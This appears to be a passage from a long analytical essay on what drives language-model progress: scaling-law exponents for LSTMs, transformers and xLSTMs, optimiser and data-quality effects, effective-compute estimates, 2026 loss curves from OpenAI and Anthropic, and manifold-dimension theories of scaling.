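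Their next experiment compared whole designs, using transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that loss fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer was therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute.

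The transformer's advantage grows with compute because the two power laws have different exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. If an LSTM trained with compute C reaches the same loss as a transformer trained with C/f, the multiplier f is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the multiplier. In the experiments, it was 7.9 at a high loss and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2017, it would be about 77.

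Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 352-fold reduction in required compute to the move from the LSTM to the early transformer, at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues did, contributed a further factor of 3.7. This doesn't change the network's design, but its benefit also grows with scale because the two recommendations diverge as budgets increase. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, most of it an estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token. Together, these factors give a reduction of about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

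If this is right, the gain can't be cleanly divided between design and scale. A laboratory that adopted the transformer but kept a tiny budget would have cut its compute needs by a factor of about eight. One that trained an LSTM on a 2023 budget would have wasted nearly all its compute by comparison. This counts against the claim that scale alone caused the gain. It fits Gwern's strong version of the hypothesis much better, since Gwern assumed that researchers must first find an architecture that scales.

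It also means that measured progress depends on the starting point. If each year's models are compared with an LSTM, algorithms appear to improve continually as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything. Mixture-of-experts shows a constant multiplier of 2 when the baseline is an ordinary transformer instead.

The figure of 3,360 is fragile because it relies on a long extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the largest runs, judging by the size of the models, used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figure assumes around 100,000 times as much compute. Even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25 percent moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can scale. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate and checked that a second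 layer made it worse, but they trained it by tracing errors back over only 32 tokens at a time, and they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs. They say that more searching might narrow the gap.

Critics also object that the study tested about half a dozen techniques, while recent models combine dozens. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models with detailed public recipes, use hundreds of small experts, compressed attention, and new balancing and training methods, none of which the ablations included. Gundlach and colleagues reply that their study covers only the years up to 2023. That is a fair answer about the history they set out to explain, but their finding that small refinements add little still applies only to one period and one small network. They also accept that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might have effects that grow with compute.

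### Newer designs and optimisers

The LSTM's poor exponent does not hold for all recurrent networks. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network that some of them had helped develop. Their 672 training runs covered models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM reached a lower loss at every compute budget. This advantage came from its coefficient, since its exponent was, if anything, slightly lower than the transformer's, at 0.047 against 0.050 when both had 22 tokens per parameter.

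The reason is mostly that the xLSTM needs less compute. A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so that part of its work grows with the square of the passage length, while the xLSTM's work grows in proportion to the length. With passages of 8,192 tokens, the compute saved allows a larger network. Beck and colleagues found that when each design used its compute best, the two had roughly the same loss at the same size, so the xLSTM's advantage came mainly from being larger. Gwern's guess that recurrent networks would have worked looks more plausible given this result than given the LSTM results. But the xLSTM took years of redesign, and it alternates its recurrent layers with the same plain layers that transformers use.

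Some modifications to the transformer seem to change the exponent. Chen and colleagues tested two of them on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The first inserts a small operation at a few points in the network, which rescales the running total of the layers' outputs and adds back an early layer's result. It requires almost no extra computation, and its multiplier over a standard transformer rose from 1.12 to 1.25 across that range. The second starts training with a shallower network and duplicates its middle layers partway through. When the two were combined, the multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55.

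To check the trend, Chen and colleagues trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest earlier run in that series. It did slightly better than the fitted law predicted. It also matched the estimated benchmark score of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute, but the two models were trained on different text, so the reduction in compute cannot all be attributed to design. If the fitted laws continue to hold, the multiplier would reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

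A rise from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute is growth of about 9 percent for each factor of ten. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues report for their retro and modern transformers imply growth of roughly 10 percent, which they describe as little difference in scaling. The two groups disagree more about how to describe the measurements than about the measurements themselves. Both effects are small compared with the near-doubling that came with the LSTM's replacement, though even 10 percent growth becomes substantial over many factors of ten.

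Evidence on optimisers is more mixed. AdamW is the standard choice, and Muon is its most prominent challenger. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds exponents near 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, with multipliers of 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for the modified version. This would mean that the two challengers improve only the coefficient of the scaling law, not its exponent. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one result in which Muon matched AdamW with 52 percent of the compute at very large scale, and another in which Muon's advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Muon's lead shrinks with scale, while that of a new optimiser, ADANA, grows.

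*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives a fitted law under which Muon falls behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The law's constants imply a gap of only about 0.002 in loss. This is smaller than the fits' typical errors of 0.003 and 0.005, so Muon may not actually fall behind at that size.

Even plain gradient descent has produced contradictory results. Gundlach and colleagues found that it scaled about as well as AdamW, while *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports exponents of 0.005 for gradient descent and 0.021 for AdamW on five small transformers. Tuning may explain much of this difference. When Chen and colleagues trained the network containing their rescaling operation with settings tuned for the standard transformer, its better exponent disappeared. Comparisons can therefore hide a real difference if every design gets the same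 settings, or create a false one if a favoured design is tuned more carefully. This also matters for the theoretical proposal in *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that design and data change only the coefficients.

### Crossing models with data

Each of these comparisons used the same text for the rival designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the design and the text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. They then trained combinations, such as a 2019 recipe on 2025 text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss depends on the text, they compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

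At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent. The sum of a fixed effect for the model recipe and a fixed effect for the training data accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a developer could have gotten most of the benefit of 2025 data with a 2019 network.

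Test scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han trained repeated copies with different random seeds to get firmer estimates. The choice of tests may matter more than the noise. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance. If the classifier favours text that resembles exam questions, some of the factor of 12 comes from a closer match between the text and the tests.

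Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than a factor of about 3, with high uncertainty. They relied on a study by Li and colleagues, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most historical web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. Li and colleagues claimed a factor of 10 for their own new collection, so the newest collections seem to account for much of the difference between the two estimates.

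The experiment is also small, with a largest budget of about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget would train a network of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, has about 9 billion tokens, which is enough, so the factor of 12 mainly reflects which text the models were trained on rather than how much was available. A run as long as GPT-3's would have had to go through OpenWebText more than 30 times, so the growth of public collections would matter much more at that scale.

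Patel and Han expect selection to matter less for large models. A small network has little capacity, so every useless page takes up room that better text could have used, while a large one can absorb a lot of poor text and still learn from the rest. The result for models may instead understate the gains from better design. Both the oldest and the newest recipe are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a test with a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot detect improvements that matter only in far larger runs.

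### Filtering, repeating and rewriting text

Filtering can in principle do more than lower the coefficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite a result by Sorscher and colleagues (2022) that, with the right measure for choosing which examples to discard, error can fall exponentially with the amount of data instead of as a power law. Each extra batch of well-chosen examples would then cut the error by a constant fraction, which is a much faster improvement than a power law gives. Gains in practice have been smaller, and most of the collections that Li and colleagues compared differed only moderately.

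Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. If a developer keeps one page in fifty, a large model must train on the remaining pages many times. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a small, excellent dataset give worse results than fewer passes over a larger, more ordinary one. The problem is acute for leading models, which Patel and Han say train on up to 100 times as much text as the compute-optimal ratio recommends, so that the finished model is small enough to run cheaply.

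Models gain less from each repetition of their training text because they begin to memorise it. Developers counter this with weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero, and larger models need more of it. Chen and colleagues tried another remedy while training models for ten passes over 100 million tokens. They had some models run the same middle layers several times in a loop, which deepens the computation without adding parameters. The best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Adding loops took 2.2 times less compute to match the best result from enlarging the network.

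On fresh text, by contrast, sharing layers in this way wasted compute. The better design therefore depends on whether new text is available, and a ranking made when text was plentiful may not hold when it is scarce.

Synthetic text, which language models write for other models to learn from, is a possible way around the shortage. Kimi K2's developers had a model rephrase passages on mathematics and general knowledge, and found that this worked better than repeating the originals. Chen and colleagues mention HRM-Text, a looped model with 1 billion parameters that was trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text for about $1,500. It competed with models two to seven times its size on reasoning tests. But it learned from pairs of instructions and responses instead of ordinary text, so it is hard to say how much of its performance came from the data and how much from the design. Patel and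 Han did not test synthetic text, and they consider it a crucial open question whether such text can extend a collection without harming the model.

In 2023 a critic argued that the success of small models trained on textbook-like text refuted the scaling hypothesis. Gwern replied that data quality had been part of the argument from the start. On this view, nearly all training text is useless and the right selection would be many orders of magnitude smaller, but nobody is yet good enough at choosing it, so developers train on everything. Earlier attempts to choose threw away things that mattered. Amodei's list of seven factors also included the quality and breadth of data.

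The reply is consistent with what both had written. But if better data counts as a success for scaling, then a 12-fold saving at fixed compute can't count against the hypothesis, which no longer has much to do with the amount of compute. Gwern does warn elsewhere that careful curation may introduce hand-made knowledge that eventually holds models back. By that standard, the history of web filtering is rather encouraging. OpenWebText relied on Reddit users' taste, while more recent filters rely on measuring what helps a model, which takes computation but little subject expertise. Patel and Han pass on Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do much of this work by training models on different data and seeing which performs best. That would be close to the meta-methods Sutton recommended.

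### The engineering that scaling requires

A small network that trains well will often fail to train at all if it is made ten times deeper. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters and passes the results on. If every layer enlarges the numbers by 10 percent, after 100 layers they are nearly 14,000 times larger. If every layer shrinks them by 10 percent, they end up close to zero. The corrections that flow backwards through the network during training grow or shrink in the same way, so the early layers receive either huge adjustments or almost none.

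Engineers deal with this partly through initialisation, the choice of the parameters' random starting values. A sum of many random terms grows with the square root of their number, so a wider layer needs starting values that are smaller by the same factor to keep its output steady. Residual connections help with depth by adding each layer's result to a running total, which leaves a direct path through the network. Normalisation rescales the numbers at regular points. Gundlach and colleagues found in their ablations that some of these choices saved little compute, but they note that such techniques can make training much more stable and reliable.

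The best learning rate is just as sensitive to network size. Training diverges if the rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low. Trying several rates on the largest network would take too much compute, so researchers find the best rate for small networks and fit a rule to predict it for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues fitted theirs by trying eight learning rates at each of 11 network widths, and Chen and colleagues fitted a separate rule for every design. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* stresses that methods with similar results on small models can behave very differently when such rules are used to scale them up. With plain gradient descent, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer once each training step used more than 128 examples.

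Software errors can also stay hidden until a model is large. If a bug leaks a faint trace of the next token into the input, a small network may never learn to use it, while a large one learns to get the answer from it and stops learning to predict. Large runs also need programs that split one network across thousands of chips and keep them all busy. These programs don't reduce the amount of arithmetic, but the runs would be impossible without them.

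Compute multipliers are a poor measure of this work. They compare the compute that two designs need to reach the same loss, so no multiplier exists if one design breaks down before reaching it. Patel and Han make a similar point about their own factor of 3.7, arguing that model research probably contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, more than by improving efficiency. A developer in 2019 with a modern compute budget could not have used it well with the methods of the time.

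Amodei allows for this work but treats it as clearing obstacles. The rescaling operation tested by Chen and colleagues makes it hard to separate clearing obstacles from improving the design, because it fixes the kind of numerical problem Amodei had in mind and also improved the exponent. In a deep transformer, the running total grows from layer to layer, so each later layer changes it by a smaller fraction, and the deepest layers do almost nothing. The operation shrinks the total back to a standard size so that later layers have a larger effect.

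## What drove the gains in frontier models from 2022 to 2026

Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP for each of their models. A frontier model takes around a million times as much, and a controlled comparison at that size would mean paying for two frontier runs. The evidence about what made frontier models better therefore comes mostly from models that developers happened to build, and compute, data and methods tended to improve together in those models.

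### Separating compute from algorithms

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula much like Chinchilla's, except that each parameter and token counted for more the later a model appeared, and they treated that increase as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 22,000-fold over the period, or about 2.5-fold a year. But later models were also larger, so the fit could easily attribute gains from compute to algorithmic progress, or the reverse.

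*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 test scores to put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. A single test is little use for tracking progress over a long period, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. On the shared scale, each model gets a number for its capability and each test a number for its difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

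The next step relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues looked at LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, three families of models that Meta had each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168. They attributed any gain that compute didn't explain to b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

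On these figures, better recipes supplied slightly more than half of the yearly gain of 0.55 units. The rest, about 0.25 units, matches the formula's prediction for 4.5-fold yearly growth in compute. The split is rough because the two rates come from slightly different sets of models.

Researchers often express such results as effective compute, the amount of compute an older recipe would need to match a newer model. Suppose a developer's new model uses ten times the compute of its model from a year earlier and scores 0.6 units higher. With k at 0.168, the old recipe would need about 36 times the compute to gain 0.6 units, so effective compute has grown about 36-fold. The increase in actual compute accounts for a factor of 10, and the better recipe accounts for the remaining factor of 3.6.

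The answer changes a lot with k. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20, which would mean effective compute grew 20-fold and the recipe contributed only a factor of 2. The LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12, which would mean growth of nearly 150-fold and a factor of 15 from the recipe. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out, so their range for the yearly reduction runs from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. The low end would mean all the gains came from compute and none from recipes, while the high end would mean compute contributed little by comparison.

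The formula also assumes that k never changes. If a new design makes each extra unit of compute more productive, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the yearly reduction will be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't have enough data to test it.

The category b includes anything that raises test scores without raising the recorded training compute. Better network designs count, as do better text, which Patel and Han found more valuable than better models, and letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A sixfold yearly gain in b therefore does not imply a sixfold yearly gain from better network designs.

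### OpenAI's loss curve

Loss measures the results of pretraining more directly than test scores do, but for years the leading companies rarely published it. In November 2026 Pachocki released OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, to support a proposal that developers use loss to set shared safety limits. OpenAI measured each model after pretraining, on a fixed sample of its own code held out of the training data.

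OpenAI had used its code for a similar purpose before. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company forecast the model's final loss on that code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The forecast was highly accurate, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). All the runs used the same methods, so the result is good evidence of the effect of compute alone. The 2026 figures are harder to interpret because they compare models built years apart with different methods.

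overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) both give Pachocki's main values. The losses are in natural logarithms, so they convert easily into the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean):

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model, or ability that Pachocki associates with this level |
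|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45 percent | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47 percent | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 percent | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the loss fell to about 0.76. Solutions then began to appear one after another in its internal chat threads. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't establish that lower loss produced the solutions.

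In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pretraining) and from the shift to models that reason before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

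This is a reasonable reading, though flat loss doesn't prove that pretraining methods stopped improving. A developer that reaches the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model has made algorithmic progress, but a chart of loss against date can't show it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness but wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would do much to show what caused the gains at OpenAI. Compute would explain them if all the models lay on one curve, and better methods would if the later models fell well below the curve of the earlier ones.

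Some of the chart's shape may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new method packed the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could hide a real improvement, but it couldn't by itself produce a steep fall two years later. Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

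### The break of February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data. On this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, whose loss is lower still.

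The slow line averages over a very uneven period. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, more than a slope of 0.022 would produce in three years, and a long flat stretch followed. The factor of seven therefore compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had largely stalled, and explaining much of the difference requires explaining that stall.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks public information explains most of the gains. In *gw's Shortform*, gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. On this account, the company then fixed its problems and used the accumulated improvements and chips all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition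 together. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again, perhaps in several overlapping steps. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

AI systems may also have begun to speed up AI research. Huxiu relays two examples from the work on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining. One researcher traced a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. Pachocki thinks that many advances in pretraining research could come in quick succession as early as 2027, as they did in mathematics once the models were good enough.

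The dates make help from AI an unlikely cause of the break itself. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish only 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and a model that appeared around then depended on research from the months before, when the agents were presumably weaker still. By October the agents could finish 46 percent, so their help more plausibly explains why loss kept falling quickly in the autumn.

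If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the decline should slow once the company has used up its delayed ideas and spare chips. If AI agents are now doing a growing share of the research, the decline should continue at the same pace or get faster. The data so far cover less than a year after the break, which is too short to tell which account is right.

The break does not show the effect of compute alone in either case. In gw's account, the same few models got both extra compute and two years of new methods, which makes the two effects very hard to separate.

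Tests of ability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. The loss figures measure how well a model predicts the next token immediately, while many tests let it write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A company can therefore raise its models' scores for years by training them to use that reasoning better, without lowering the loss. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis, but it fits the flat stretch in loss well.

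### What reinforcement learning added

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show that capability can improve substantially with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the two models had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. With k at 0.168, that difference is equivalent to about an 80-fold increase in training compute.

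Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, raised the same problem in response to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It therefore misses much of what makes a finished model capable.

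In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on a capability index still rose over time, at 52 percent of the rate of the best open-weight models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other training text. Roughly half of the recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better next-token prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' closed models.

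Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can answer that reinforcement learning is scaling too. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. A comment in the 2025 LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes the horizon's recent acceleration to the amount of reinforcement learning rapidly catching up with the amount of pretraining, which it had almost done for xAI's Grok 4. According to the comment, once the two are level, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, so catching up would be a one-time gain that moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

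This account fits Amodei's version of the hypothesis, which requires an objective that can keep scaling, but not necessarily next-token prediction. Someone still has to devise training that can use the compute, and other things changed at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists more reinforcement learning, more compute spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning, all within a few months. It found an acceleration around then in three of its four measures.

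The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains were largest where developers had focused their training, and more compute brought a smaller general benefit than the other measures imply. However, a single test is only weak evidence for this.

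When progress sped up at different companies is also evidence about the cause. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain in capability nearly doubled from about April 2024, from 0.35 units to 0.69, although their method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on artificial data that had none. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, that the speed-up was specific to OpenAI and came with reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

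Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents. According to Huxiu, METR's researchers also think AI assistance was probably an important reason, though they can't exclude others. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up for the same reason OpenAI had about a year earlier, which was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody proposed coding agents as the cause of OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when the agents weren't good enough. If nostalgebraist is right, each company sped up when it adopted a particular method at scale, which is hard to explain by growth in computing power that both companies shared.

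### Anthropic's models and the replies

Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's does, and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

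If Ord is right that GPT-4 took about 70 times GPT-3's compute, it used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model at Anthropic's limit used less than five times as much. In Ho and colleagues' formula, five times the compute adds 0.27 units of capability. GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4 in 2025, and the best models of 2026 are well beyond GPT-5. Even if k were twice as large as the estimate from the LLaMA models, compute would explain only about half of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

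Kaplan's remark about public estimates also applies to the sixfold figure, because analysts outside the companies have to rely on such estimates. If an analyst overstates a recent model's compute by a factor of two, the formula attributes to compute 0.12 units of improvement that came from the recipe, or about 40 percent of a year's algorithmic progress. If analysts overstate compute more for recent models than for older ones, the true rate is faster than sixfold.

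Supporters of scale can reasonably reply that many improvements help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that such improvements account for most of the historical gain they could trace.

But an old method's benefit grows only while compute is growing. If Anthropic's best models stayed within five times GPT-4's compute, the transformer's advantage over older designs can't have increased much since GPT-4. Later gains would then have to come from newer methods or better data, even if those also work best at large scale. The reply shows that a large compute budget was necessary, which few critics deny, but the new methods were necessary too.

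The other reply is that researchers need compute to find algorithmic improvements. A method that looks very good in a small network may fail in a large one, so a company has to test its ideas at considerable scale, and a company with more chips can test more of them. The compute figure for a final training run excludes these tests. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research but still holds that algorithmic progress dominated.

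If this reply is right, compute did cause much of the progress, but not in the way the scaling hypothesis describes. Under that hypothesis, a simple network improves as it grows. On this account, the networks grow rather little, and companies use the extra chips to find better ways to train them. That is closer to the weak version of the hypothesis that Gwern attributed to DeepMind, in which people must still invent the parts and compute matters partly because it helps them search. Measuring the effect would require figures for how much compute each company uses for experiments and the improvements those experiments produced.

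### Sutskever's age of research

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another laboratory, told Patel in an interview that the age of scaling was over. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, and said that from about 2020 to 2025 companies mostly scaled up a recipe they knew would work. He noted that text for pretraining was finite, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers.

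The loss figures are evidence against the idea that pretraining was nearly exhausted. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply within months of the interview. Raschka, who had argued in 2025 that pretraining was not levelling off, sees the figures as support for his view. He thinks pretraining had merely become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention.

Sutskever's emphasis on research holds up better. Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit for recent gains, and even gw's account, which plays down the break, relies on two years of accumulated research. But Sutskever was hoping for new ideas about how models learn, since he thought they generalised far worse than people. Much of the research behind the 2026 models seems to have been more ordinary. Raschka gives figuring out how much code to put in the training mix as an example of work that may still bring gains.

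His doubt about a hundredfold increase remains untested. A hundred times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a twentieth of that.

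## Theories that trace the curve to the structure of the data

Several theories attribute both the power law in the loss and the size of its exponent to the data. According to these theories, the images or text already contain a power law, which causes the one in the network's loss. Depending on the theory, the power law in the data is in its geometry, the strength of its patterns, how often each skill is needed, or the statistics of words.

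Hestness and colleagues had already suspected that the exponent depends on the task or the data. But many mechanisms produce power laws, so matching the shape of the curve is weak evidence for any one theory. A much harder test is to predict the exponent from a separately measured property of the data.

### Dividing a surface into smaller pieces

Suppose a surveyor models hilly land with flat tiles, each tilted to match the slope beneath it. The remaining error comes from the land's curvature and shrinks with the square of a tile's width. Halving the width cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth, but takes four times as many tiles. In d dimensions, the same reduction takes 2^d times as many tiles. With N tiles, the squared error is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d).

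*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) applies this reasoning to neural networks. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and the number of parameters limits how many pieces training can adjust independently. Near the best possible prediction, next-token loss behaves like a squared error, so the two should scale with the same exponent.

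The dimension d is usually far smaller than the number of pixels in an image. Photographs of one face may have a million pixels each, but they differ mainly in lighting, angle and expression, so they lie close to a surface, called a manifold, with only a few dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a network maps its data onto a manifold that keeps only the features relevant to the task, and uses extra parameters to divide the manifold more finely.

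If d is 40, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times as many parameters. The theory also explains why the power law holds over such a wide range of sizes. The models of Kaplan and colleagues spanned a factor of two million in size. With d at 40, going from the smallest model to the largest would make each piece only about 30 percent narrower, which is too small a change for the curve to bend much.

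To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d without using the loss. They recorded the activity in a trained network's final layer for thousands of inputs, and divided each input's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. On a two-dimensional surface, this ratio is more than two for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions it is more than two for about one point in a thousand, so they could estimate d from the distribution of the ratios.

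Sharma and Kaplan first tested the theory on artificial tasks. A "teacher" network with random parameters and 2 to 19 inputs supplied the correct answers, and "student" networks of increasing size learned to imitate it. The measured dimension d matched 4 divided by the exponent almost exactly. When a teacher added together separate functions of three and six inputs, the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but the exponent matched the six-input part alone. Sharma and Kaplan had predicted this, because a network can learn the two parts separately and its performance is then limited by the harder one. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 also fitted the formula quite well.

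Language did not fit nearly as well. The size exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. The first attention layer gave 50 to 80, close to the required value, but they did not count it because that layer alone doesn't determine the prediction. They also point out that 4/d is a minimum for the exponent, since a network can learn a function with a simple structure faster. The language result is consistent with that minimum, but this rules out very little because a d of 90 only requires the exponent to be at least 0.044.

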